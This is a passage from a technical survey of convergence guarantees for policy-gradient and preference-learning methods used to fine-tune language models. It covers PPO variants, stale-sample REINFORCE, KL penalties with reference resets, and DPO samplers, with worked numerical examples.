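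*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) claims the first proof that a variant of PPO-Clip reaches the best policy. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* reports a stronger result by Dai and colleagues (2026), who prove linear convergence to the global optimum with several clipped steps per batch. The proof requires KL regularisation and a bound on the sum of the step sizes within a batch. A fixed reference policy would shift the optimum away from the best response, so the next section covers PPO variants that reset the reference policy.

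Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, stay closer to practice by including a critic, a second model that predicts rewards. They prove that the gradient and the critic's error both shrink at a rate of $T^{-2/5}$ over $T$ updates under a suitable schedule. With fixed settings, their bound levels off at an error that depends on the batch size, the clipping range and how far the policy may drift on each batch. They also assume that every action's probability stays above a fixed minimum, which rules out convergence to a policy that always gives the best response.

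*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) also treats reusing old samples as a source of error to control. Its bound on the squared error includes a term that grows with the square of the learning rate times the number of updates.

### Stale samples without a correction

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* studies the effect of leaving out the ratio. Its algorithm, RE($S$), draws samples from a frozen copy of the policy, takes $S$ gradient steps to raise their reward-weighted log-probability, then refreshes the copy. RE(1) is ordinary REINFORCE. Self-training methods such as STaR and RAFT similarly generate responses with the model, select the good ones, and train the model to imitate them.

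Let $q$ be the frozen policy and $J(q)$ its expected reward. The average update direction is

$$\sum_a q(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a).$$

Dividing the weights $q(a)r(a)$ by their sum, $J(q)$, turns them into a probability distribution,

$$\tilde q(a)=\frac{q(a)\,r(a)}{J(q)},$$

and the update direction becomes

$$J(q)\sum_a\tilde q(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=-J(q)\,\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

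Each stage therefore fits the policy to a fixed target, the frozen policy reweighted by reward. This objective is concave in the logits, unlike the expected reward.

In the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 and probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the target probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The second-best response goes from 2.5 times as probable as the best to twice as probable, whereas the first ordinary gradient step raised this ratio. If every stage fitted its target exactly, $b$ stages would give $\pi_b(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,r(a)^b$, and the best response would overtake the second-best after five stages. These exact updates are natural policy gradient steps with $\log r$ as the reward and a learning rate of 1.

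With right-or-wrong rewards, one exact fit would remove every wrong answer.

### Two phases and a final $1/t$

In practice, $S$ steps fit the target only partly. The paper proves convergence to the best response for every fixed $S$ if the best response is unique, all mean rewards are positive and the learning rate is below 4 divided by the highest reward. If $d$ is the suboptimality gap at the start of a stage, the stage improves the expected reward by an amount of order

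$$\min\{\eta S d^2,\ d\}.$$

As long as $d$ is larger than about $1/(\eta S)$, each stage removes at least a fixed fraction of the gap. After that, the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/t$, where $t$ is the total number of gradient steps. A matching lower bound shows that no choice of $S$ improves this final rate.

Near the optimum, the target differs little from the frozen policy, and the $S$ steps are too few to move the policy far. The samples are then nearly on-policy, so RE($S$) behaves like ordinary REINFORCE.

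The fixed fraction can be very small. For $\eta=0.4$, a highest reward of 1, a reward gap of 0.2 and a best response whose probability never falls below 0.2, the proof guarantees a reduction of only 0.03 percent per stage. With $S=100$ and an initial gap of 0.4, the bound on the length of the first phase is about 900,000 steps, though the actual phase may be much shorter.

### Escaping from a weak start

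One theorem in the paper assumes a unique second-best response and a starting policy that gives the best response a small probability $x$ and splits the rest among the other $K-1$ responses in fixed proportions. To come within less than half the reward gap of the optimum, RE(1) needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps, while RE($S$), for a suitable $S$ of order $1/x$, needs at most on the order of $\frac1x\log\frac1x$ steps.

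The slow case is the stall at the second-best response. At first, the best response's logit hardly moves because its probability is so small. Meanwhile, the $K-2$ poor responses fall until they are about as improbable as the best one, so each of their logits drops by about $\log(1/x)$. The logits keep a constant sum, which means the second-best response's logit rises by about $(K-2)\log(1/x)$. Relative to the second-best response, the best response then has probability of order

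$$x\cdot x^{K-2}=x^{K-1},$$

and recovering from such a low probability $p$ takes on the order of $1/p$ steps. With $x=0.01$ and ten responses, this is of order $10^{18}$.

RE($S$) avoids the stall because its target always increases the best response's odds by at least a factor of the best reward divided by the second-best. To keep this gain, the policy must fit the target closely. The best response has so little probability that even halving it would add only an amount of order $x$ to the KL divergence, so the fitting error must be well below $x$. The error after $S$ steps is at most of order $1/S$, so $S$ has to be of order $1/x$. Each stage then raises the log-odds by at least a fixed amount, so about $\log(1/x)$ stages are enough.

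The constants in this guarantee are large. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.2, the learning rate is 0.5, $x=0.01$, and the other two responses are equally likely. The proof's choice of $S$ is then about 1.2 million, and its bound on the total is about 110 million steps. By a small-step approximation, ordinary REINFORCE needs only about 12,000. For these three responses, the bound falls below the REINFORCE estimate only when $x$ is smaller than about one in three million. In the paper's simulations, discussed in a later section, stale samples help at much larger values of $x$.

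### When stale samples do not help

The theorem compares the two methods only from a weak start. From a good start, both have the same final rate, and a large $S$ can lengthen the first phase. The right $S$ also depends on $x$, which is unknown before training.

The requirement that rewards be positive also matters. Adding 10 to every reward leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged but shrinks the ratio between the top two rewards from 1.25 to about 1.02. In the earlier three-response example, the best response would then need 50 exact fits instead of five to overtake the second-best.

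Subtracting a baseline can do more harm. If the rewards are measured relative to the frozen policy's average, the update for each logit becomes $\eta\,q(a)(r(a)-J(q))$, which stays the same throughout the stage. In the three-response example with learning rate 1, every step adds 0.08 to the best response's logit and 0.10 to the second-best's. After 100 steps, the best response's probability has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover uncorrected RLOO or GRPO updates on stale samples, because their weights are negative for below-average responses. Importance weights would correct the average gradient, but training would then follow the ordinary gradient again, with the same stalls.

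The analysis also assumes infinitely many samples at every step, so each update includes the best response in exactly the right proportion. With $x=0.001$ and eight draws, 99 percent of batches don't contain the best response, and training on such a batch lowers its logit. The theorem covers only a single prompt with independent logits, so it doesn't show how fitting the samples for one prompt would affect responses to others.

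## KL penalties and resetting the reference policy

Stale samples can prevent a stall because each stage trains the policy towards a nearby fixed target. A KL penalty can also prevent one if the reference policy is updated during training. With the usual fixed reference, the policy can still stall despite the penalty.

### How the penalty enters the gradient

With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the gradient for the logit of response $a$ is

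$$\pi(a)\,\bigl(\tilde r(a)-\tilde J\bigr),\qquad \tilde r(a)=r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

where $\tilde J$ is the policy's average of $\tilde r$. This is the ordinary gradient with an adjusted reward. A response loses reward if it has become more probable than under the reference, and gains reward if it has become less probable.

Training normally starts at the reference, where all the logarithms are zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first step. In the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, a step with learning rate 1 changes the logits by 0.08, 0.10 and −0.18, as before. With $\beta=1$, the adjusted rewards are then 0.94, 0.72 and 0.20, and the second step changes the logits by 0.064, 0.044 and −0.108, so the best response is already gaining on the second-best. With $\beta=0.01$, the second step still raises the second-best response's logit more, by 0.083 compared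 with 0.075 for the best.

A strong penalty therefore helps the best response early in training, but it also limits how far the policy can improve. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, bound this cost. For one prompt with a single best response $a^*$, their bound on the suboptimality gap of the penalised optimum is

$$\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

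In the example this is 1.61 for $\beta=1$ and 0.16 for $\beta=0.1$, while the true gaps are 0.27 and 0.05. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows the same trade-off in simulations with five responses, a uniform reference and a million steps. The learned policy stays close to the reference at $\beta=0.5$ and approaches the policy that always gives the best response as $\beta$ decreases towards 0.02.

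### Convergence rates with a fixed reference

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) calls the theory of KL penalties a straightforward extension of the theory of entropy bonuses. In a bandit, a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ with $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ added to each reward. The linear convergence that Mei and colleagues proved for the entropy bonus therefore also holds for the KL penalty, with the same weakness that the rate is proportional to the lowest probability any response has during training. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends linear convergence to non-tabular policies.

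Nika and colleagues study log-linear policies, in which the logit of a response is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features and training adjusts the weights. They multiply the gradient by the pseudoinverse of a matrix built from the features, and prove that after $t$ steps the shortfall in the penalised objective is

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-(t-1)}\right).$$

The theorem assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to the prompts in the data are linearly independent. Nika and colleagues consider this unrestrictive because one can always construct other features that satisfy it. But the assumption requires at least as many features as prompt-response pairs, which is impossible for a language model. Under this assumption the matrix also cancels, and the logits move exactly as they would under the ordinary gradient of a tabular policy. The exponent must therefore include an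 unstated constant that depends on the smallest probabilities. For rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, the worst response has a probability of 0.00004 at the optimum. Even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows, reducing the remaining error by a factor of $e$ can take about 8,000 steps.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* gives a bound that doesn't depend on probabilities during training. Huang and colleagues also use log-linear policies and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. Training starts at the reference. After $t$ exact gradient steps at a suitable learning rate, the shortfall is at most

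$$\frac{D^2}{2\beta t}\left(1+\frac{D}{\beta}\right)e^{D/\beta},$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between two responses' features multiplied by the length of the reward's weight vector. In the proof, the gradient never points away from the target weights, so the distance to them never increases. The starting distance is proportional to $1/\beta$, which limits how rare a response can become compared with its probability at the target.

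In the three-response example, $D$ is about 1.8. The bound is roughly $28/t$ for $\beta=1$ and $2.3\times10^{10}/t$ for $\beta=0.1$. A strong penalty makes the problem easy because its solution is close to the reference policy.

### Why a fixed reference reacts too late

In the coverage-collapse problem with $\varepsilon=0.001$, the reward gap is 0.003, and training can reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ only if $\beta$ is at most about 0.0022. At that limit, if the best response's odds against the second-best have already fallen by a factor of 1000, the penalty adds $0.0022\times\log 1000\approx 0.015$ to the reward gap.

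This correction is too small to stop the fall. Under Mei and Osband's condition for policies that almost always give the second-best response, the best response now gains probability only if it is at least 27 times as probable as all the poor responses combined, compared with 166 times without the penalty. At the start of training, the best response is only a third as probable as the poor ones combined, and this ratio stays below about four during the collapse. The correction also weakens as the best response becomes rarer, because it is multiplied by that response's probability.

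A much stronger penalty would prevent the collapse, but it would also make the optimal policy under the penalised objective worse. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy for this problem still gives a poor response 27 percent of the time.

Reversing the KL divergence removes the factor $\pi(a)$ from the correction. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) penalises the divergence from the reference to the policy. In the tabular case, the gradient of this penalty pushes each logit in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)-\pi(a)$. If the best response's probability has fallen from 1/6 under the reference to 0.0003 and the penalty strength is 0.0022, the usual penalty pushes its logit up by about 0.000005 per unit of learning rate, and the reversed one by about 0.0004. The paper uses the reversed penalty to derive an inequality that guarantees linear convergence, but the proof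 requires the penalty's curvature to outweigh the non-concavity of the expected reward.

### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues keep the usual penalty and move the reference. Their method, Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD), starts from the original policy $\pi_0$ and repeats two steps:

1. Make the latest policy $\pi_n$ the new reference. The target for this round is the penalised optimum, which is proportional to $\pi_n(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.
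2. Train the policy until it is close to this target, and call the result $\pi_{n+1}$.

If every round reached its target exactly, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

If each round is solved exactly, resetting the reference policy after every round follows the path of natural policy gradient with learning rate $1/\beta$. After $n$ rounds, the policy is the optimum for a fixed penalty of $\beta/n$ towards the original reference, so resetting reaches no policy that a weak fixed penalty could not. Resetting helps because each round is a strongly penalised problem, which ordinary gradient steps can solve.

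For the bound on the error, let $p_n$ be the probability of an optimal response after $n$ rounds, $r^*$ the highest reward, $J_n$ the expected reward and $Z_n$ the number that rescales the probabilities in the next round. For an optimal response the update gives

$$\log\frac{p_{n+1}}{p_n}=\frac{r^*}{\beta}-\log Z_n .$$

Averaging the same identity over all responses drawn from $\pi_{n+1}$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n+1}\,\|\,\pi_n)=\frac{J_{n+1}}{\beta}-\log Z_n .$$

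Subtracting the second equation from the first and using the fact that KL divergence is never negative,

$$\frac{r^*-J_{n+1}}{\beta}\le\log p_{n+1}-\log p_n .$$

Summed over the rounds, the right-hand side collapses to $\log p_n-\log p_0$, which is at most $\log(1/p_0)$. The expected reward never falls, so the last gap is no larger than the average gap, and

$$r^*-J_n\le\frac{\beta\log(1/p_0)}{n}.$$

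The average gap over prompts is at most $\beta\log C_0/n$, where $C_0$ is the original policy's coverage coefficient. An exact round never lowers the probability of an optimal response, so coverage cannot collapse.

For the three-response example with $\beta=1$:

| Rounds | Best response | Second-best | Suboptimality gap | Bound on the gap | KL divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
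| 1 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.267 | 1.61 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.101 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.051 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 1.39 |

### How accurate each round must be

Real training only approximates each target, and the errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that $N$ rounds still work if every round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{n+1}\,\|\,\text{target})\le\frac{1}{64\,C_0\,N^2\,\log(eN)} .$$

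The final suboptimality gap is then at most $\beta\log(2C_0)/N$. For most prompts (at least a fraction $1-1/(2\sqrt{\log(eN)})$), the policy also keeps at least half of the original probability of an optimal response throughout training.

With a coverage coefficient of 6, $\beta=1$ and a target error of 0.05, the theorem requires $\log(12)/0.05$ rounds, which rounds up to 50. Each round must come within a KL divergence of about 0.0000002 of its target. The coverage guarantee then holds for at least 77 percent of prompts.

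The tolerance is this small because losing a rare response changes the KL divergence very little. Removing a fraction $x$ of the best response's probability $p$ adds only about $px^2/2$ to the divergence when $p$ is small. A round with tolerance $\delta$ can therefore remove a fraction of about $\sqrt{2\delta/p}$, and $N$ rounds can remove about $N$ times as much. To keep the total loss moderate, $\delta$ must be of order $p/N^2$, which matches the theorem apart from the logarithm.

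### Solving the rounds with gradient steps

PPO-NoClip, the first version of APMD that Huang and colleagues analyse, resembles PPO. Each round draws a batch from the latest policy and takes many gradient steps on the penalised reward, using importance weights because the samples become stale. There is no clipping. Let $B$ be the length of the longest feature vector multiplied by the length of the reward's weight vector. With $\beta=B$, the total number of gradient steps and of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ are

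$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_0B^3}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_0B^3\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is now the allowed probability of failure, $d$ is the number of features and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms.

The strong penalty again keeps every policy close to its target. During a round, no importance weight exceeds $e^8\approx 3{,}000$, and no response is more than $e^4\approx 55$ times as probable under the target as under the current policy. These limits don't depend on $\varepsilon$, but they are not small. A variant that draws fresh samples for every gradient step has a similar guarantee without importance weights, so the benefit of the reference does not come from reusing samples.

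For the coverage-collapse problem at $\varepsilon=0.001$, the expression $C_0B^3/\varepsilon^3$ is about 17 billion, compared with at least $4\times10^{25}$ steps for training without a penalty. The theory provides weaker evidence against using a fixed reference with a penalty, because the proven minimum for that method at this accuracy is only about 680 steps. Even with the hidden constants set to 1, the bound for PPO-NoClip falls below the proven minimum only when $\varepsilon$ is less than about 0.00006. At ordinary accuracies, the evidence for preferring resets to a weak fixed penalty therefore comes from simulation. In an exact-gradient run with a reset every 100 steps, PPO-NoClip converged faster than training with a fixed reference, and its coverage kept improving.

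The guarantee also requires far more steps per round than the simulation needed. The number is of order one divided by the tolerance, or about 5 million in the worked example, ignoring constants. According to Huang and colleagues, practitioners commonly take one to four steps per batch.

### What clipping adds

The limits on importance weights rely on the policy being log-linear. PPO-Lite, which is meant for other policies, keeps the penalty and the resets, and clips the importance weights to the range from $e^{-2R/\beta}$ to $e^{2R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest possible absolute reward. This is the narrowest range that is certain to leave the target unclipped. With the recommended $\beta=R$, the range is 0.14 to 7.4, much wider than the usual 0.8 to 1.2. An upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a penalty about 11 times as strong as the recommended one.

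With clipping, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how large the importance weights become during training. It is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_0R^3\,(\log|\Pi|+\log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^3}\right),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. For a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ can be as large as 11 billion.

This result assumes that training solves each round accurately enough, and it does not bound the number of gradient steps needed to do so. The clipped objective has kinks at the edges of the clipping range, which makes it harder to optimise. For the log-linear policies of PPO-NoClip, the KL penalty already controls the importance weights, and clipping brings no theoretical benefit. Whether clipping can preserve coverage without a KL penalty is an open question.

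### Fitting log-ratios to rewards

The target can also serve as the solution of a regression problem. As in the derivation of DPO, taking logarithms of its formula gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_n(y)}=r(y)-b,\qquad b=\beta\log\sum_z\pi_n(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

A policy that satisfies this equation for every response is the target policy. One can therefore draw responses from $\pi_n$ and minimise the squared difference between the two sides, without importance weights.

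The constant $b$ is unknown, so KimiPO, modelled on the method used to train the Kimi language models, replaces it with the average reward. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, $b$ is 0.67 and the average reward is 0.60, so even a perfect fit would miss the target slightly. Raising $\beta$ to 5 narrows the gap by lowering $b$ to 0.616. KimiPO therefore needs a penalty that grows like $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, which means more rounds, but its objective is convex for log-linear policies. A variant estimates $b$ from a group of about $1/\varepsilon$ responses. It takes fewer gradient steps by a factor of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ but needs more samples by the same factor.

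Rebel-OnPolicy draws two responses to each prompt and fits the difference of their log-ratios to the difference of their rewards, so $b$ cancels. DPO cancels $b$ in the same way, but its online versions usually keep the original policy in the log-ratio. These versions therefore have the same target as a fixed KL penalty and are prone to the same collapse, even though they use fresh samples.

Leaving out constants, logarithms and the allowed probability of failure, the bounds are:

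| Method | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | $C_0B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C_0B^3d/\varepsilon^3$ |
| PPO-Lite, general policies | no bound | $C_0R^3/\varepsilon^3$ times the log of the number of policies |
| KimiPO | $C_0^{5/4}B^{7/2}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $C_0^{5/4}B^{7/2}d/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | $C_0B^3/\varepsilon^3$ | $C_0B^3/\varepsilon^3$ |

Rebel-OnPolicy needs far fewer samples when there are many features, because the target fits every pair exactly and there is no noise to average out. Noisy rewards would remove this advantage.

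### The assumption of linear rewards

Every bound on gradient steps in the table assumes that the reward is linear in the policy's own features. Huang and colleagues show that this is equivalent, up to a constant for each prompt, to requiring that the policy can represent the target of every round. If two responses to a prompt have the same features but different rewards, no choice of weights can make the policy prefer the better one. PPO-Lite replaces linearity by assuming directly that the policy can represent all the targets.

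For a tabular policy the assumption always holds, but $B$ can be large. If 500 of 1,000 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, $B$ is about 22 and $B^3$ is about 11,000. For a language model, a log-linear policy means training only a final layer on frozen features. Those features would have to capture exactly what makes one answer better than another. Actual fine-tuning also changes the features, which the theory doesn't cover.

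### Losing the tie to the original model

Resetting the reference policy removes the protection that a fixed reference offers against errors in the reward model, because each round limits only the distance from the previous policy. In the three-response example, the KL divergence from the original policy rises towards $\log 5\approx 1.61$ (last column of the table of rounds).

Suppose the reward model wrongly scores a nonsense response 0.1 above the best one, and the original policy gives it once in a thousand draws. A fixed penalty with $\beta=1$ raises its probability to only 0.15 percent. With exact resets, the nonsense response reaches about 43 percent after 50 rounds and 99 percent after 100. This risk is smaller when the rewards come from a reliable program that checks answers.

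Several training recipes already reset the reference. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath resets it whenever it retrains its reward model, while ProRL and DeepSeek-R1 reset it periodically. The ProRL team found that a penalty towards a fixed reference could come to dominate the training loss and slow learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces sudden resets with a reference that follows a moving average of the policy's parameters, but this reference eventually drifts away from the original model too.

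*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) keeps part of the tie. The target in its method, DAR, is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)^{\alpha}\,\pi_n(y)^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A$ is the reward minus a baseline and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the original policy. If every round reached its target, the log-ratio to the original policy would shrink by the factor $1-\alpha$ and grow by $A/\beta$ each time, levelling off at $A/(\alpha\beta)$. This limit is the optimum for a fixed reference with penalty $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the best response in the example would level off at about 74 percent and the nonsense response at about 1 percent.

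## Learning from compared pairs of responses

The policy gradient methods in the previous sections need a numerical reward for each response. DPO needs only a rater's choice between two responses, and its loss is easier to optimise than the expected reward. How fast DPO learns depends mainly on which pairs the rater sees.

### A convex loss

With tabular logits, the normalising sums inside the DPO loss cancel. For a pair in which $y_w$ won against $y_l$, the loss is

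$$-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl(\theta_{y_w}-\theta_{y_l}\bigr)-\beta\bigl(\theta^{\text{ref}}_{y_w}-\theta^{\text{ref}}_{y_l}\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The function $-\log\sigma(u)$ is convex, and $u$ is linear in the logits here, so the loss is convex in the logits. Its average over any fixed distribution of pairs is also convex. The standard guarantee for gradient descent on smooth convex functions therefore applies, although it did not apply to the expected reward.

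The gradient shows what the sampler contributes. Let $\pi^s(a,b)$ be the probability that the sampler draws $a$ and $b$, in either order. Let $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ be the policy's implied reward, and let

$$E(a,b)=\sigma\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)-\sigma\bigl(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\bigr)$$

be the difference between the raters' preference and the one the policy implies. A gradient step changes the logit of $a$ in proportion to

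$$\beta\sum_b\pi^s(a,b)\,E(a,b).$$

The factor $\pi(a)$ from the policy gradient is gone, and the sampler's probabilities take its place. For the example with rewards 1, 0.8 and 0, reference probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and $\beta=1$, the first gradient is:

| Sampler | Best | Second-best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses uniform | 0.062 | 0.031 | −0.094 |
| Both responses from the current policy | 0.038 | 0.047 | −0.085 |

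The best response gains most under uniform sampling, but the second-best gains most under on-policy sampling, as it did with the ordinary policy gradient. At the start of training the policy implies no preference, so $E(a,b)$ is close to $(r(a)-r(b))/4$. With on-policy pairs, the sum is then about half of the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)(r(a)-J)$. The sampler also changes with the policy, so there is no longer one fixed convex loss to minimise.

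### Why uniform sampling leaves a linear error

Shi and colleagues track the error variable

$$\delta(y,y')=\bigl(r(y)-r(y')\bigr)-\bigl(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\bigr)$$

for every pair of responses. Training starts at the reference policy, where all implied rewards are zero, so each $\delta$ starts as a true reward difference and is at most 1. The largest $\delta$ bounds how far the policy falls short of the best penalised objective.

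Substituting the gradient step into the definition gives the recursion

$$\delta_{t+1}(y,y')=\delta_t(y,y')-\eta\beta^2\alpha\sum_z\bigl(\pi^s(y,z)E_t(y,z)-\pi^s(y',z)E_t(y',z)\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that depends on the sampler. (The equation as printed has $\beta$ in place of $\beta^2$, but the proofs have the square.) With $K$ responses, uniform sampling, $\alpha=2K^2$ and $\eta=1/(\beta^2K)$, this becomes

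$$\delta_{t+1}(y,y')=\delta_t(y,y')-\frac4K\sum_z\bigl(E_t(y,z)-E_t(y',z)\bigr).$$

Close to the optimum, $E(y,z)$ is approximately the slope $\sigma'(r(y)-r(z))$ times $\delta(y,z)$. If every slope were 1/4, the sum would be $K\delta(y,y')/4$, since $\delta(y,z)-\delta(y',z)=\delta(y,y')$ for each $z$. One step would then remove the error up to terms of order $\delta^2$. But the slope is 1/4 only when the two responses have equal rewards, and it falls to 0.197 when their rewards differ by 1. One learning rate cannot match several slopes, so part of the linear term remains after each step.

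Shi and colleagues prove their lower bound with three responses, whose rewards are 0, 1/3 and 1, because two responses give only one slope, which a particular learning rate could cancel. With these three rewards, uniform sampling from a start close to the optimum converges no faster than linearly for any learning rate up to $2/(3\beta^2)$. Their upper bound for uniform sampling is $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. To prove it, they show that implied reward differences never exceed 1.214, which keeps the logistic curve from becoming too flat.

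### Samplers that cancel it

The remedy is to draw each pair with a weight proportional to $1/\sigma'$, so that all the products of weight and slope are equal. This weight has a convenient form:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(u)}=2+e^{u}+e^{-u}.$$

The constant 2 comes from pairs sampled uniformly, and the exponentials come from pairs in which one response has probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ and the other to $e^{-r(y)}$. The sampler mixes these two kinds of pair, so it compares good responses with bad ones more often than uniform sampling does. The difference is small, since a pair whose rewards differ by 1 gets 27 percent more weight than a pair with equal rewards.

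The DPO-Mix-R sampler needs the true reward, which would make comparisons unnecessary if it were available. DPO-Mix-P uses the policy's implied reward $\hat r$ instead. For both samplers, the linear term cancels at $\eta=1/(\beta^2K)$, and the new error is at most a constant times the square of the previous error. The constant is 0.5 for DPO-Mix-R and 0.611 for DPO-Mix-P, which gives the bounds $0.5^{2^T-1}$ and $0.611^{2^T-1}$.

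The table compares the three bounds with the largest error in the three-response example under exact gradients:

| Steps | Uniform: bound | Uniform: example | Mix-R: bound | Mix-R: example | Mix-P: bound | Mix-P: example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.064 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.61 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.011 | 0.125 | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.008 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.03 | $10^{-7}$ |
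| 5 | 0.07 | 0.00007 | $5\times10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-20}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-20}$ |

The separation is real, but uniform sampling converges much faster than its bound guarantees. Shi and colleagues describe DPO-Mix-P as slightly slower than DPO-Mix-R, which is true of the bounds. In this example, DPO-Mix-P is faster because DPO-Mix-R overshoots on the first step.

None of these bounds depends on the number of responses, the reference probabilities or the penalty strength $\beta$. A response that the reference policy gives once in a million draws causes no delay, because a uniform sampler draws it as often as any other. However, $\beta$ does affect how much an error in $\delta$ can distort the policy's probabilities. With an error of 0.07, the ratio of two probabilities can be off by a factor of $e^{0.07/\beta}$, which is 1.07 at $\beta=1$, 2 at $\beta=0.1$ and about 1,100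 at $\beta=0.01$.

### Rescaled steps and noise

Each response appears in only a small share of all pairs, so the average gradient for its logit is small, and the update multiplies this gradient by $2K^2$ before applying the learning rate. This scaling is harmless with exact gradients, but with a single sampled pair, the first update would raise the winner's implied reward by $K$ and lower the loser's by $K$. With $K = 1{,}000$ responses, each of these rewards would change by 1,000, even though the true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

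Shi and colleagues also analyse noisy gradients. Let $\nu$ be the scale of the noise in each component, relative to $\beta K$. If $\nu<1/576$, then after about $\log_2(1/\nu)$ steps the root-mean-square error of $\delta$ is at most $14\nu$ for DPO-Mix-R. The same holds for a version of DPO-Mix-P that discards some of the pairs on which the policy already implies a very strong preference. With $\nu=1/600$, nine steps reduce the error to at most 0.023.

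If the noise comes from sampling pairs and labels, its variance at the first step is about $2(K-1)$ divided by the number of pairs, where $K$ is the number of responses. Reducing the noise to $\nu=1/600$ then takes more than a million comparisons per step for three responses and about 700 million for 1,000.

Under noise, the theorem also no longer guarantees quadratic convergence, only linear convergence to the noise level. Shi and colleagues have no guarantee for uniform sampling with noise, because noise can push the implied rewards to where the logistic curve is nearly flat. They leave a matching lower bound open, so theory does not settle whether the mixed samplers keep their advantage when there is noise.

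For a language model, uniform sampling would produce almost nothing but gibberish. In the version meant for practice, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy, but their theorems do not cover this change. They also say that their analysis neglects the problem of exploring a very large response space.

### How each on-policy round helps the next

If the pairs are sampled from a policy, a response that the policy rarely gives seldom appears in them, so the labels contain little information about it. Suppose there are only two possible responses, their rewards differ by 0.92, $\beta=0.2$, and the reference policy gives the better one 1 percent of the time. The penalised optimum then gives each response about half the time. But of 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy, only about 200 contain both responses. The rest compare a response with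 itself, which gives no information about the rewards.

Those 200 comparisons still determine the reward difference to within about 0.16. Once trained on them with the DPO loss, the policy typically gives the better response between 31 and 69 percent of the time. If it then draws 10,000 new pairs, at least about 4,300 will contain both responses. The reference policy would have to draw about 217,000 pairs to get as many.

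In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this effect for log-linear policies $\pi_\theta(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(y)}$. The feature vector $\phi(y)$ has $d$ entries and length at most 1, and the parameter vector $\theta$ has length at most $R$. They assume that the target $\pi^*$ is also in this class, with parameters $\theta^*$. In each round, their algorithm draws $n$ pairs from the latest policy, collects labels, and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch alone, keeping the reference policy fixed.

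Their measure of coverage concerns features, not the probability of an optimal response. It is the smallest number $C$ such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under $\pi^*$ is at most $C$ times the variance under the sampling policy. In the two-response example, the reference policy has $C\approx25$, which is also the ratio between the shares of useful pairs under the two policies. Let $C(r)$ be the largest value of $C$ among sampling policies whose parameters lie within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$.

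One round takes a policy at distance $r_k$ from the target to one at distance $r_{k+1}$, where, with high probability and up to logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,\beta^2\,n}\;C(r_k).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest variance of the features in any direction under $\pi^*$. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

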